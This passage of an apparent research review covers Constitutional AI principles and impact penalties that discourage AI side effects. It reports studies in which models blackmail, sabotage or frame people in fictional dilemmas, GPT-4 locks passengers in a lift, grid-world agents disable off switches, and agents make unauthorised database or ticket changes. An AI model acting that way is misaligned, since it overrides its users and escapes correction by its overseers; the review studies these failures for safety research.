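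Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, asked whether one broad idea could replace a list of specific principles. The specific principles targeted five traits: stated desires for power, self-preservation, self-replication and an identity of one's own, and a tendency to take risks. The broad set had nine differently worded principles, all about the good of humanity. The most controlled comparison used the same questions and answers for both sets, so only the principles differed.

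Kundu and colleagues tested the preference models on nine sets of about 1,000 questions, each with a harmless answer and at least one risky one, and counted how often a model scored the harmless answer higher. The models using specific principles did slightly better overall. Those using broad principles came close on some traits, but on questions about an AI's identity they favoured the harmless answer only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers suggest that this trait is less closely connected to what is good for humanity.

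The broad principles worked only for the largest preference model (175 billion parameters), not the next largest (52 billion). With specific principles, the 52-billion-parameter model already did reasonably well on survival, risk and power.

The broad principles did better than the specific ones on two tests outside the targeted traits. One test had 500 pairs of answers for which four crowdworkers had agreed on the less harmful one, and the other had 438 comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A version trained on a wider range of questions was better at identifying conventional harm than a preference model trained on human judgments of helpfulness and harm.

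Kundu and colleagues then used the broad preference model to train a chatbot. With human feedback on helpfulness added, the chatbot was nearly as helpful and harmless as one trained on Anthropic's usual principles, and it expressed much less desire for power or survival. A version trained without that feedback became evasive after about 250 training steps. Its harmlessness rating depended on how harm was described. Crowdworkers, who were told to prefer the less evasive of two harmless answers, rated it lower as training went on. On an automated score from 0 to 4, which didn't penalise evasion, it was the least harmful of the three chatbots compared.

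More recently, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also found that small models had difficulty following broad principles, though the pattern is messy. In *C3AI*, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 58 of Anthropic's principles. Another model of the same size then compared its answers with the original model's, one principle at a time. The trained model won about 63 per cent of the comparisons on avoiding aggression but only 25 per cent on putting humanity first. The researchers conclude that models follow specific rules about what to avoid more easily. But the lowest score, 23 per cent, was for a negatively worded principle about ethical sensitivity, and a broad, positive principle called "Triple H" scored 58 per cent. A low score might also mean that the small judge misunderstood the principle.

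The wording that suits a model may differ from the one that best captures what people want. When Kyrychenko and colleagues had a model choose between answers using 185 different principles, positive wording raised the odds of matching human choices by 27 per cent.

### Training on cases and on reasons

Developers can also train a model on examples of good behaviour, without stating a principle. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that this can improve a test score without improving behaviour more widely. Their tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 took such an action 22 per cent of the time.

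Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, and the rate of misbehaviour fell only to 15 per cent. When the answers also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Nearly tripling this data, to 85 million tokens (word fragments), reduced it to about 1 per cent. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits.

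In another data set, a user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice. Three million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour on the original test as much as the 85 million had, and the resulting model also did best on a general audit of misbehaviour. The quality of the advice mattered. Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's long statement of how Claude should act and why, and without this step the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent.

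Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. This reduced its blackmail rate from 65 per cent to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These experiments separate principles from cases less cleanly than the 2023 study separated broad principles from specific ones, because the advice data also differed from the test-like cases in subject, format and the way Claude revised it. The fall from 15 to 3 per cent is easier to interpret, because the dilemmas were of the same kind and the reasoning was the main change. A plausible explanation is that a stated reason favours one level of description, which cases alone leave open. "Don't blackmail engineers" and "don't harm people to get what you want" both fit examples of an AI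 declining to blackmail an engineer, just as rewards with and without a penalty for lava both fit Alice's training map.

Training on principles doesn't guarantee that a model will adopt them as its own. Kutasov and colleagues found that models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. Most of the experiments used small and mid-sized models, so it is unclear how the results change with scale.

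### Borrowing the model's concepts

The case for broad principles is that a model has already learned a lot about what people value. A sentence about the good of humanity carries very little information by itself, far less than Marklund and colleagues' bound could require in a complicated world. The model supplies the rest from its training text, which covers many situations the designer never considered. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes a related argument about Anthropic's current constitution, which contrasts predictable but rigid rules with adaptable judgment. In principle, favouring judgment makes a model more robust when circumstances change.

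Kundu and colleagues themselves raised the main objection, which is that a broad principle leaves its interpretation to the AI. That interpretation depends on culture, language and era in ways nobody can tell from reading the principle. A designer may approve of the principle without knowing which outcomes the model will treat as good for humanity.

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, for example, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm. A passenger told it that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their safety.

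He and colleagues also measured how much interpretations vary. Five language models judged whether answers from real chatbot conversations complied with each of 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's principles. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the cases. For a rule that answers must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the judges disagreed in more than 85 per cent of cases, compared with the roughly 94 per cent expected if each had tossed a coin.

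That figure probably overstates the problem for training. Many everyday conversations have nothing to do with humanity's benefit, so it is unclear what complying with the rule would mean in them. In Constitutional AI, a model also judges which of two answers fits a principle better, which may be easier than deciding whether one answer complies. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that the words alone determine the concept. Telling the judges how to interpret a rule, for example narrowly or broadly, often reduced disagreement, but only a few such instructions helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

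Inferring principles from choices doesn't reliably reveal the concept either. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) describes two models that each produced a list of principles to explain the same human preferences. The lists predicted new choices with similar accuracy (65.7 and 66.0 per cent), but one emphasised understanding the user's concerns and relationships, while the other emphasised practical advice and inviting the user to say more.

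A designer can instead spell out the concept. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a definition of harassment that runs to more than 300 lines, with each rule meant to settle a borderline case. People can inspect the definition and argue about it. But it settles only the cases its writers anticipated, and the model still has to interpret its words. Specific principles therefore also rely on the model's concepts, though they leave less to its interpretation.

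Courts handle a similar problem by adding decided cases to their rules. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that alignment researchers can learn from this. Each decision clarifies what a rule means, and the judge's reasons help later judges apply it. The value of reasons fits what Kutasov and colleagues found about cases with and without them. Working from cases also lets the designer check how a model applies "good for humanity" before using its judgments as a reward.

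The objection is therefore much stronger against a broad principle that nobody has tested on cases. Comparing several models would be an easy way to find the cases where a principle is unclear. Agreement between them would be weaker evidence than disagreement, because models that learned from similar text may make the same mistake or share a concept that differs from the human one.

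## Side effects measured as changes to the state of the world

A designer can reward a robot for carrying a box across a room, but she can't list everything it shouldn't disturb on the way. An *impact penalty* lowers the reward whenever the robot changes its surroundings, so she doesn't have to say in advance which changes are bad. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) explain that this might work because people have already arranged most environments to suit themselves, so a large unplanned change is more likely to be harmful than helpful. But the designer still has to decide what counts as a change, which depends on how she describes the world.

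### Baseline, deviation and weight

Most impact penalties have the form

total reward = r(s) − β · d(s; s′).

Here r is the task reward, s is the actual state, and s′ is the baseline state that the penalty compares with s. The deviation d measures how different the two states are, and β is the weight of the penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the penalty's weight, β, with two tasks. In one, a robot can save a little time by breaking a vase in its path. In the other, it has to break eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the small gain from the shortcut but not the large reward for the omelette. A strict rule against irreversible changes would forbid both the shortcut and the omelette.

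Finding a suitable weight β may be difficult. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, consider starting with β so high that the AI does nothing, then lowering it until the AI does something useful. They warn that a designer might lower β a million times without any effect, and that the next reduction might take the AI straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

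The choice of baseline can also give the agent bad incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a restaurant with sushi on a conveyor belt, and under two of the three deviation measures they tried, the robot took the dish off the belt before a customer could eat it. If the baseline is instead what would have happened if the agent had never acted, the agent can have a reason to undo its own work. In another simulation, a robot earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Under several penalties it then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing.

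Comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step removes this incentive, but it also removes good reasons to undo things. Lindner and colleagues describe a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot is penalized when it opens the door and gains nothing by closing it. Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline, for example when the agent is driving a car.

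### Why particles are too fine

The simplest deviation measure is 0 if the actual state is the same as the baseline and 1 if it is different. If the states are microstates, and the baseline is what happens when the robot does nothing, every other action gets a deviation of 1, because the robot can't even lift an arm without moving some air. Carrying the box carefully and burning down the house therefore get the same penalty, β. If β is large, the robot stands still. If β is small enough for the robot to act, the penalty doesn't affect which action it chooses, because it is the same for all of them.

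If the baseline is a world in which nobody switched the robot on, the robot incurs a penalty of β even when it stands still, and the penalty never affects its behaviour.

A designer could instead measure how far the particles have moved. This would separate small disturbances from large ones at first, but many physical processes are chaotic, meaning tiny differences grow. Disturbing a little air today may change the weather some weeks from now, which would leave most of the air molecules in the region in different places. That happens whether the robot breaks the vase or walks around it, and the atoms of the vase add almost nothing to the total.

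Armstrong and Levinstein call distinguishing important changes from trivial ones the fundamental challenge for low-impact AI. It doesn't matter if the atoms of the US president are slightly to the left of where they would have been, but it matters a great deal if an AI kills everyone. A list of particle positions contains both differences without indicating which is important.

### Twenty billion questions

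Armstrong and Levinstein's main proposal, which they call "twenty billion questions", is to coarse-grain the world with an enormous number of variables. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Let V_w be the list of values that these variables take in a world w. Two worlds v and w count as the same if every value matches:

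v ≅ w if and only if V_v = V_w.

This is an equivalence relation like List's, and its groups are the macrostates. Continuous quantities need rounding into ranges first.

The penalty compares two probability distributions over these macrostates. Let X be the event that a signal passes along a wire and switches the AI on, and ¬X the event that something blocks the signal. (The designers route the wire through an unstable gas, so that ¬X has a small but real chance of happening.) The penalty is the largest gap in the probability of any macrostate:

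R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|.

This comparison would be useless without the coarse-graining. A fully specified world either contains a running AI or doesn't, so its probability is zero given ¬X or zero given X. A macrostate can occur whether or not the AI is running, as long as the designers leave out variables that directly reveal whether it is on, such as its electricity use.

The variables can include things nobody cares about, such as the rotation of Io. The hope is that an AI couldn't gain great power without changing at least some of the variables, and that each added variable makes evasion harder. The definitions can therefore be rough. For example, the stock exchange variable could be whatever signal arrives on a particular wire, even in worlds where the exchange has closed.

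Comparing probabilities also handles some chaotic effects. Suppose the AI makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob because breakfast was apricots instead of biscuits. Alice wins by one vote. The result of an election is a coarse variable, and it has changed. But if the AI couldn't foresee the effect of the apricots, Alice had about a 50 per cent chance of winning with or without the AI, and the gap between the two probabilities is close to zero. Armstrong and Levinstein think this is correct, because many minor events could have swung such a close election.

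However, the formula can understate a large change that is spread over many macrostates, and this weakness gets worse as the number of macrostates grows. Suppose that without the AI the world is equally likely to end up in any of a million macrostates, and that with the AI it is equally likely to end up in any of a million others. The AI has completely changed the future, but the probability of any single macrostate has changed by only one in a million. An AI that steers the world into a few macrostates will get a large penalty, but one that takes over and leaves most of the recorded details to chance may not.

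Refining the description can never lower half the sum of all the gaps. This measure seems much better in this example, where it gives 1, but at the level of particles it is always 1, whatever the AI does. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for softer versions of the maximum, and a designer would have to choose the version and the level of description together.

### Chaos in coarse variables

Lindner and colleagues argue that a coarser description does not remove the problem of chaos. The weather is a coarse feature, and a robot can change it just by moving around. If it rains today but not in a simulated baseline, a penalty that compares the two would penalize the robot for the rain.

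This is a strong objection to penalties that compare one actual state with one baseline state, as most of the later ones do. It is weaker against comparing probabilities, which Lindner and colleagues themselves recommend, though they knew of no impact penalty that did this in practice. The chance of rain would be about the same with or without the agent when averaged over all the small disturbances that the agent didn't cause.

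Averaging helps only while the agent can't predict chaotic effects. Suppose it knows that the voter will choose Alice after apricots and Bob after biscuits. Either breakfast then decides an election that would otherwise have been even, so the gap is about 0.5 whichever one the agent serves, unless it picks at random. The better an agent can predict, the more of its ordinary actions will incur a penalty. Making it worse at predicting wouldn't help, because it has to foresee side effects to avoid them. Exempting chaotic effects would be risky too, because an agent that knows which breakfast leads to Alice's election could serve it to make her win.

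Lindner and colleagues also point out that an advanced agent may start representing the world in finer features because they help it predict. If the penalty uses the agent's own features, the designer no longer controls the level of description. She could avoid this by fixing the penalty's variables separately, as Armstrong and Levinstein do. But a better internal model would still make the agent's predictions of those variables more precise, so the breakfast problem would remain. Armstrong and Levinstein also accept that an extremely powerful AI could set the variables to any values, but they intend the penalty to stop the AI before it becomes that powerful.

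### Relative reachability

One can also measure side effects by which states the agent can no longer reach, rather than by how different the world looks. Let R(x; y) be the agent's maximum probability of ever reaching state y from state x. (A discounted version gives less weight to states that take longer to reach.) A simple deviation measure is *unreachability*, 1 − R(s; s′), which is 1 if the agent can never get from the current state s back to the baseline s′. A drawback is that it equals 1 whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred.

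Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed *relative reachability*:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where the sum runs over all states y, and |S| is the number of states. For each state, the formula takes the loss in reachability compared with the baseline, counts any gain as zero, and averages the results.

They tested the measures on a robot that has to push a box out of its way. The robot can push the box to the right, where the box can still be moved later, or take a shorter route by pushing it down into a corner, where it gets stuck. Neither push can be fully undone, because the robot ends up on the other side of the box. Unreachability therefore gave both pushes the maximum penalty, and the robot took the shorter route. Relative reachability gave the push into the corner a higher penalty, because it rules out every state in which the box is somewhere else, and the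 robot took the longer route.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the penalties in very small simulated worlds. For each penalty, they chose the β that gave the best score by the designer's true preferences, which the agent couldn't see. Somebody building a real robot wouldn't have such a score to choose β by.

Relative reachability depends on the number of states, so it depends on the description. Suppose the robot breaks the vase, and the baseline is the intact vase (the intact blue vase, under B). The table gives the penalty under the three descriptions from the beginning of the report and under the ten-state description that refines both B and C.

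| Description | What the robot can do | States reachable before | States reachable after | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: intact, broken | Break the vase | 2 of 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| B: two colours, broken | Also repaint an intact vase | 3 of 3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| B | Not repaint | 2 of 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| C: intact, eight heaps | Also rearrange the pieces | 9 of 9 | 8 | 1/9 |
| C | Choose how the vase breaks, but not rearrange the pieces | 9 of 9 | 1 | 8/9 |
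| B and C combined | Repaint and rearrange | 10 of 10 | 8 | 1/5 |

The robot destroys the same vase however the designer describes it. Suppose the description has m states in which the vase is intact and k in which it is broken, and the robot can freely repaint the vase or rearrange its shards. The penalty is then m/(m + k), the share of states in which the vase is intact. Recording more detail about intact vases increases m and raises the penalty, while recording more about shards increases k and lowers it. If the designer records the position of every shard to the millimetre, the penalty falls almost to zero, so a finer description doesn't bring the penalty closer to a correct value.

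Unreachability is 1 in every row because the robot can never get the intact vase back. It doesn't depend on the description here, but it is also the same whether the robot breaks one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability differs between those two cases because it counts states, which is also why it changes with the description.

For a single vase, the designer can compensate by adjusting β. She would multiply it by 4.5 when moving from A to C. This doesn't work if there is something else to break. Suppose there is also a mug, which can be intact or broken, and the robot must break one of the two objects. The penalty for breaking the mug is 1/2, because breaking it rules out half the combinations of mug and vase states. The penalty for breaking the vase is 2/3 under B and 1/9 under C. The robot therefore breaks the mug under B and the vase under C, and changing β can't alter this choice,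 because β multiplies both penalties equally.

Relative reachability also becomes less sensitive as damage accumulates. If a room contains many vases, each either intact or broken, the penalty for breaking n of them is 1 − 1/2ⁿ. The first broken vase adds 1/2 to the penalty, but the tenth adds less than a thousandth. A robot that has already broken nine vases therefore has very little reason to avoid breaking another.

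### Weighting the states

Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state y a weight w_y in the sum, because people often care much more about being able to reach some states than others. The penalty becomes

d(s; s′) = Σ w_y max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0).

For the vase, one can start with A, give "intact" and "broken" a weight of 1/2 each, and divide each weight among the finer states. Under B, blue and green get 1/4 each. Under C, each heap gets 1/16. If the robot can repaint and rearrange, the penalty for breaking the vase is now 1/2 under all three descriptions.

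Weights don't remove every difference. If the robot can't rearrange the pieces, the penalty for breaking the vase under C is 15/16, because the robot also loses the ability to reach the seven other heaps. To bring the penalty back to 1/2, the designer has to treat all the heaps as a single state when she calculates what the robot can reach.

Either way, she needs to know that the difference between intact and broken matters and the differences between heaps don't. If she knows this, she could have used A from the start. Weights are more useful for things a grouping can't express, such as a vase being worth more than a mug. But then she has to know what things are worth, and the penalty was supposed to spare her from specifying that.

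Lindner and colleagues give an example in which it is hard to avoid judging which side effects are worse. An AI runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste it releases. Measuring waste by mass treats oxygen and poison as the same, so the AI may choose a reaction that produces a little poison over one that produces a lot of oxygen. If the penalty's weight, β, is high, the plant shuts down, and if β is low, it may release poison. The designer has to separate the two kinds of waste and say which is worse, and she can get this wrong just as she can get an ordinary reward wrong.

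Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback. This looks manageable for the vase, since people would quickly show that they don't care how the shards lie. But Krakovna and colleagues also say it is unclear how well an agent can learn a general rule about side effects from human oversight, because this depends on how varied the training situations are. Lindner and colleagues raise another option, in which the agent asks a person when the penalty is high. A crude description would then cause unnecessary questions more often than bad decisions, although the agent would still miss any harm that the description doesn't record.

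A related method, attainable utility preservation, replaces the states with a set of reward functions and measures changes in how well the agent could do on each one.

### Software agents and databases

Chaos is much less of a problem in software. Khurdi (2026, *No Task Fails Every Time*) ran the same actions on five fresh copies of a database and found that only the timestamp columns differed. An evaluator can therefore compare almost the complete state before and after an agent acts, which isn't possible with a physical room.

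*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) measures side effects by comparing snapshots of the data before and after each of 224 office tasks in copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. Every record the agent adds, deletes or alters must match a change the task calls for, or differ only in an ignored field such as the time of the last update. Any other change gives the agent a score of zero for the whole task. The test doesn't cover effects outside the snapshot. For example, the copies need not reproduce notifications, so an agent could bother many people without losing points.

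Khurdi's own benchmark, AgentRelBench, also compares the whole database with a list of permitted changes. In one task, the agent should reopen an incident but leave an unapproved change request alone. An existing checker tested only whether the incident was open and whether the request's status had changed. By Khurdi's measure, three models caused damage in 20 runs of this task. The checker passed 18 of those runs because the agents had edited fields it didn't test, such as the description or the closing notes. Some of these edits may have been trivial, but any change not on the list counts as damage, so the count depends on what the list's author thought to permit.

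Khurdi also rates the severity of the damage in a run by the worst single change. When one agent wrongly reassigned 189 support cases, Khurdi still rated the run "low" because reassigning one case is a minor error. Unreachability has the same defect when it scores a hundred broken vases the same as one.

A before-and-after comparison can also account for what people can undo. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, let small language models work on nine kinds of database, then tried to restore the protected records that were lost, using each system's own recovery tools. In Cassandra, agents lost protected records in 62 of 432 trials (14.4 per cent), but automatic snapshots recovered all of them. In ClickHouse, recovery reduced the rate of loss from 15.7 to 3.9 per cent. ClickHouse had the highest rate of loss before recovery and Cassandra the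 fourth highest, but afterwards they had the two lowest.

These figures depend on how soon somebody notices the mistake. Kaya and colleagues attempted recovery within seconds, and by default ClickHouse can restore a deleted table for only eight minutes. The figures also depend on which records are counted. Across all nine systems, 215 of the 392 trials with permanent loss affected only a backup copy of the orders table. In 154 of those, the agent's instructions were to remove everything not on a list that omitted the backup. If only original records count, the rate for MySQL falls from 15.3 to 7.2 per cent. The scoring could also be too coarse. One agent renamed a table without losing any rows, and the scorer counted the table as lost.

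*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a benchmark that uses the log of an agent's actions instead of snapshots, so it also counts changes that the agent later reverses. Eleven models each attempted 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2 per cent of runs. For example, when a user asked for a reply to a customer's complaint, four of the models also commented on a related support ticket.

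Under looser rules, the rate falls to 13.3 per cent if agents may make any extra change to an item they had permission to edit, and to 7.6 per cent if only changes visible to outsiders count. The ranking of the models changes much less, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.83 with the original order. A company choosing between these models would therefore get a similar ranking from any of the three rules, but one deciding whether a model is safe enough to use would need to decide which changes matter to it. People don't always agree on that. When three annotators judged whether 106 of the changes were authorised, they reached no clear majority on 28 of them.

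## Side effects measured as lost abilities

A broken vase matters because nobody can put flowers in it any more. This suggests measuring a side effect by what it stops people or machines from achieving, not by how different the world looks. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) turned this idea into a penalty called *attainable utility preservation*.

### Attainable utility preservation

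The designer gives the agent its task reward R and a set of n *auxiliary* reward functions. The agent doesn't try to maximise the auxiliary rewards. It estimates how well it could do on each of them, and incurs a penalty for any action that changes the estimate. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the expected discounted reward that the agent would collect, by auxiliary reward i, if it took action a in state s and then followed the best policy for that reward. With ∅ for doing nothing and β for the penalty's weight, the agent's reward becomes

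R(s, a) − (β/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The 2019 version divides by the total of the Qᵢ(s, ∅) instead of by n, so multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by ten does not change the result. Relative reachability is a special case in which each auxiliary reward is for reaching one particular state and only losses count.

The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, because a penalty on losses alone would allow an agent to disable its off switch. If an agent expects somebody to turn it off, disabling the switch improves its prospects on almost every auxiliary reward.

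The formula can still underestimate such a gain. Suppose the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step it stays on. With γ = 0.996, an agent that stays on forever collects a total discounted reward of 250. An agent that does nothing for one step can still disable the switch on the next, so Q(s, ∅) is 249 and the penalty is only 1. Comparing the action with doing nothing until the agent is off gives the full penalty of 250.

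Turner and his co-authors tested the method in five small grid worlds, each with one tempting side effect:

- wedging a crate in a corner
- bumping into a person
- disabling an off switch
- rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back
- stopping a pallet on its way to somebody.

Each auxiliary reward gave every state a random number between 0 and 1. With 30 such rewards and a simulation of the next nine steps, the agent got the best available outcome in all five worlds. A version that lacked the simulation disabled the off switch.

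Relative reachability failed the switch and vase tests, but Turner and colleagues attribute this to its baseline and to its counting only losses. They expect it to pass all five tests with their own choices for both, so the comparison is no evidence that rewards work better than states. Five random rewards were enough to protect the crate in the crate world, apparently because a stuck crate gets in the way of many goals at once. If unrelated goals had unrelated prospects, a designer would need an enormous number of random rewards before one happened to protect the crate.

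### Impact on what people can do

Turner (2019), in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, argues that researchers, himself included, should have asked why people find some events important instead of how different two states of the world are. Losing your keys or failing a crucial exam changes very little physically, but it changes what you can get. On this view the choice of description hardly matters, as long as it represents what you care about and doesn't put everything into a single state.

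Turner also gives an example in which the two approaches disagree. One action rotates a distant shell of the universe, which nobody can ever reach, by 180 degrees, and the other ruins the planet except for what you personally need to survive. Relative reachability gives the rotation the maximum penalty, because every state with the old arrangement is now out of reach. Yet you lose nothing you could have used when the shell rotates, and a great deal when the planet is ruined. One reply was that relative reachability gives the same answer as the other approach if its description leaves out the distant shell. So at least part of the other approach's advantage comes from deciding what to record.

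Even a person's own abilities depend on how she sees the world. A commenter on Turner's essay described people who believe in ghosts and want the ghosts to be happy. An AI that preserves how happy these people *expect* they can make the ghosts could do so by deceiving the people. Ghosts don't exist, so it is unclear what preserving their actual happiness would involve. Turner agreed that the theory wasn't ready to serve as an explicit objective.

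The theory is a plausible account of why people find events important. This doesn't directly support the penalty, because the agent doesn't know what people want and has to use auxiliary rewards instead. Those rewards have to be defined over something, and in the grid worlds they were defined over the state.

### Random rewards and the vase

In an example using the three descriptions of the vase, each state has an independent random reward, uniform between 0 and 1, and attainable utility is the reward of the best state that the robot can reach, however long that takes. The expected maximum of k such rewards is k/(k + 1). As before, the robot can repaint an intact vase and rearrange the shards of a broken one. Breaking the vase only removes options, so the penalty (before multiplying by β) is the average loss of attainable utility.

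| Description | Best reward before | Best reward after | Loss, random rewards | Loss, reward for "vase intact" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: intact, broken | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1 |
| B: two colours, broken | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| C: intact, eight heaps | 9/10 | 8/9 | 1/90 | 1 |

With random rewards, the loss is 15 times smaller under C than under A, whereas relative reachability differed by a factor of only 4.5. For m intact states and k broken ones, the loss is

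m / [(k + 1)(m + k + 1)],

which shrinks roughly with the square of k once there are many heaps. If any arrangement of matter is as likely to be desirable as any other, one of the eight heaps will probably be nearly as good as the vase. Dividing by the attainable utility beforehand, as the 2019 version does, gives 1/4, 1/3 and 1/81, so it doesn't solve the problem.

If the robot has to break either the vase or the mug, its choice reverses between B and C, as it did with relative reachability. Under B, the penalty is 0.107 for breaking the mug and 0.190 for breaking the vase, so the robot breaks the mug. Under C, the penalty is 0.047 for the mug and 0.006 for the vase, so it breaks the vase.

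The last column of the table uses a single auxiliary reward, which is 1 while the vase is intact and 0 otherwise. The loss is 1 however much detail the designer records about colours or shards, because this reward ignores it. Random rewards can also give a stable loss. If the designer draws one number for "intact" and one for "broken", and copies them to all the finer states, the loss is 1/6 under all three descriptions. The agent can therefore use a description with any amount of detail, as long as the auxiliary rewards don't vary with the irrelevant details.

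Turner responds to worries about molecules by arguing that a real agent doesn't observe the full state, so its auxiliary rewards would be functions of what its sensors detect. They could, for example, put random weights on the pixels of a camera image. If somebody paints part of a wall yellow, an agent with a reward against yellow pixels can look somewhere else, so its attainable utility barely changes. That is sensible for the wall, but the agent can look away from a broken vase just as easily, so the penalty for breaking it might also be tiny.

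### The coarsest description that respects the true reward

Krakovna worked out when a measure of this kind is independent of the description. Her argument has five steps.

1. An impact measure compares macrostates, so somebody has to group the microstates.
2. The grouping should respect the true reward, meaning that microstates with different true rewards go into different groups. Without this condition, one could put everything into a single group and the impact would always be zero.
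3. A measure is *representation-invariant* if it gives the same penalty under every grouping that respects the true reward.
4. The coarsest such grouping puts microstates together exactly when their true rewards are equal. If the auxiliary rewards are constant on these groups, splitting a group changes nothing, because all its parts keep the same reward.
5. If the auxiliary rewards vary inside a group, extra detail can change the penalty. This happens when random rewards distinguish blue vases from green ones and the true reward doesn't.

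She concludes that attainable utility is invariant only if it is defined over the coarsest grouping that respects the true reward. The same is true of relative reachability if its targets can be sets of macrostates. But to find this grouping, the designer has to know which differences the true reward depends on, and the penalty was supposed to work without that knowledge. A measure with no information about human values can't even guarantee that its grouping satisfies the condition in step 2.

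The argument is only about rewards, so the agent can still use a finer description for prediction. A vase in the middle of a table and a vase about to fall off may be equally good at this moment, so the coarsest grouping puts them together. But an agent that couldn't tell them apart would be bad at protecting vases.

The grouping arguably requires much less knowledge than the true reward. Someone choosing it must know that intact and broken vases differ in value, but not which is better or by how much. Krakovna thinks an impact measure may use some information about preferences, as long as it needs less than learning the whole reward would.

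The grouping is very sensitive to small preferences. If the vase's owner likes blue very slightly more than green, the coarsest grouping that respects the true reward is B instead of A, and the loss with independent random rewards rises from 1/6 to 1/4. People have slight preferences about many things, so this grouping might be extremely fine in a real house. The designer could avoid the jump in loss by giving blue and green vases similar auxiliary rewards, but then she has to know both which differences matter and how much.

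### The bucket of water

Stuart Armstrong, who proposed the twenty billion questions with Levinstein, gives an example of two situations that only human preferences distinguish. A robot has to cross a shallow pool, and a bucket of water is in its way. The bucket's water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. The robot would cross fastest by running straight through and kicking the bucket into the pool.

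Armstrong imagines that the bucket may contain ordinary water, water carefully balanced for an industrial process, or water from the last bath somebody's beloved husband took before he died. If people care only about having a bucketful of water, the robot can undo the loss by refilling the bucket. If they care about the balance of salts, restoring it is difficult. If they care about the exact molecules, the loss can't be undone.

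The robot can't just avoid every bucket to be safe. Almost any action does irreversible harm according to some reward function, so a robot that refused to do such harm would hardly ever act. Sometimes it should kick the bucket, for instance to put out a fire on the other side of the pool.

One reply to the industrial water example is that if the mixture is expensive, spilling it sets back every goal the water could serve by roughly the cost of making it again, so random auxiliary rewards should produce a larger penalty for spilling it. Another is that the difference may show up later. If the wrong salts would make a nuclear reactor explode, the two futures are very different even though the buckets look the same.

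These replies don't help with the bath water, which is easy to imitate and has no further use. A measure with no information about values can't treat the widow's grief as worse than mild surprise, even if her memories are physical and so make her case physically different from that of ordinary water. A robot might predict that she will behave differently after the spill, but people behave differently after all sorts of events.

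Krakovna suggested supplying the missing information through parts of the penalty. A low β would let the robot run to the fire, and weights on states or auxiliary rewards could make some water more valuable. The robot might infer these weights from how people have arranged their surroundings, which would work better for a labelled jar on a mantelpiece than for an unmarked bucket beside a pool. Lindner and colleagues likewise conclude that attainable utility preservation still requires someone to specify which tasks might matter in future.

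In a later interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna said she wasn't sure how much she liked the bucket example, but that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and free of human values. She didn't think this mattered much. Preferences could enter through the choice of description, the weights, or both. She said it was unclear whether this is any easier than learning human values in general, but a separate term for low impact might at least make the reward easier for people to interpret.

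Turner rejects the framing because he wants the penalty to stop an agent from gaining so much power that people can no longer correct it, not to tell precious water from ordinary water. Almost any goal is easier for an agent to reach with vast resources and harder if the agent is switched off, so even meaningless auxiliary rewards might be enough to detect a large change in power. *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* drew a related objection, that an AI would need a detailed understanding of human values to judge its impact on people. One reply was that slightly wrong auxiliary rewards should be much less dangerous than a slightly wrong objective.

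This is the best defence of random rewards, but it leaves the vase and bath water cases unsolved. The penalty for gaining power may also be too small. In the simplified calculation above, an agent that goes from 1,000 reachable states to a million raises its expected best reward by only about 0.001, far less than the 1/6 for breaking a vase under A. The calculation ignores time, and a powerful agent would also reach good states sooner, which would raise the penalty. Even so, critics of the method have doubted that any β would both permit interesting plans and block catastrophic ones.

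### SafeLife

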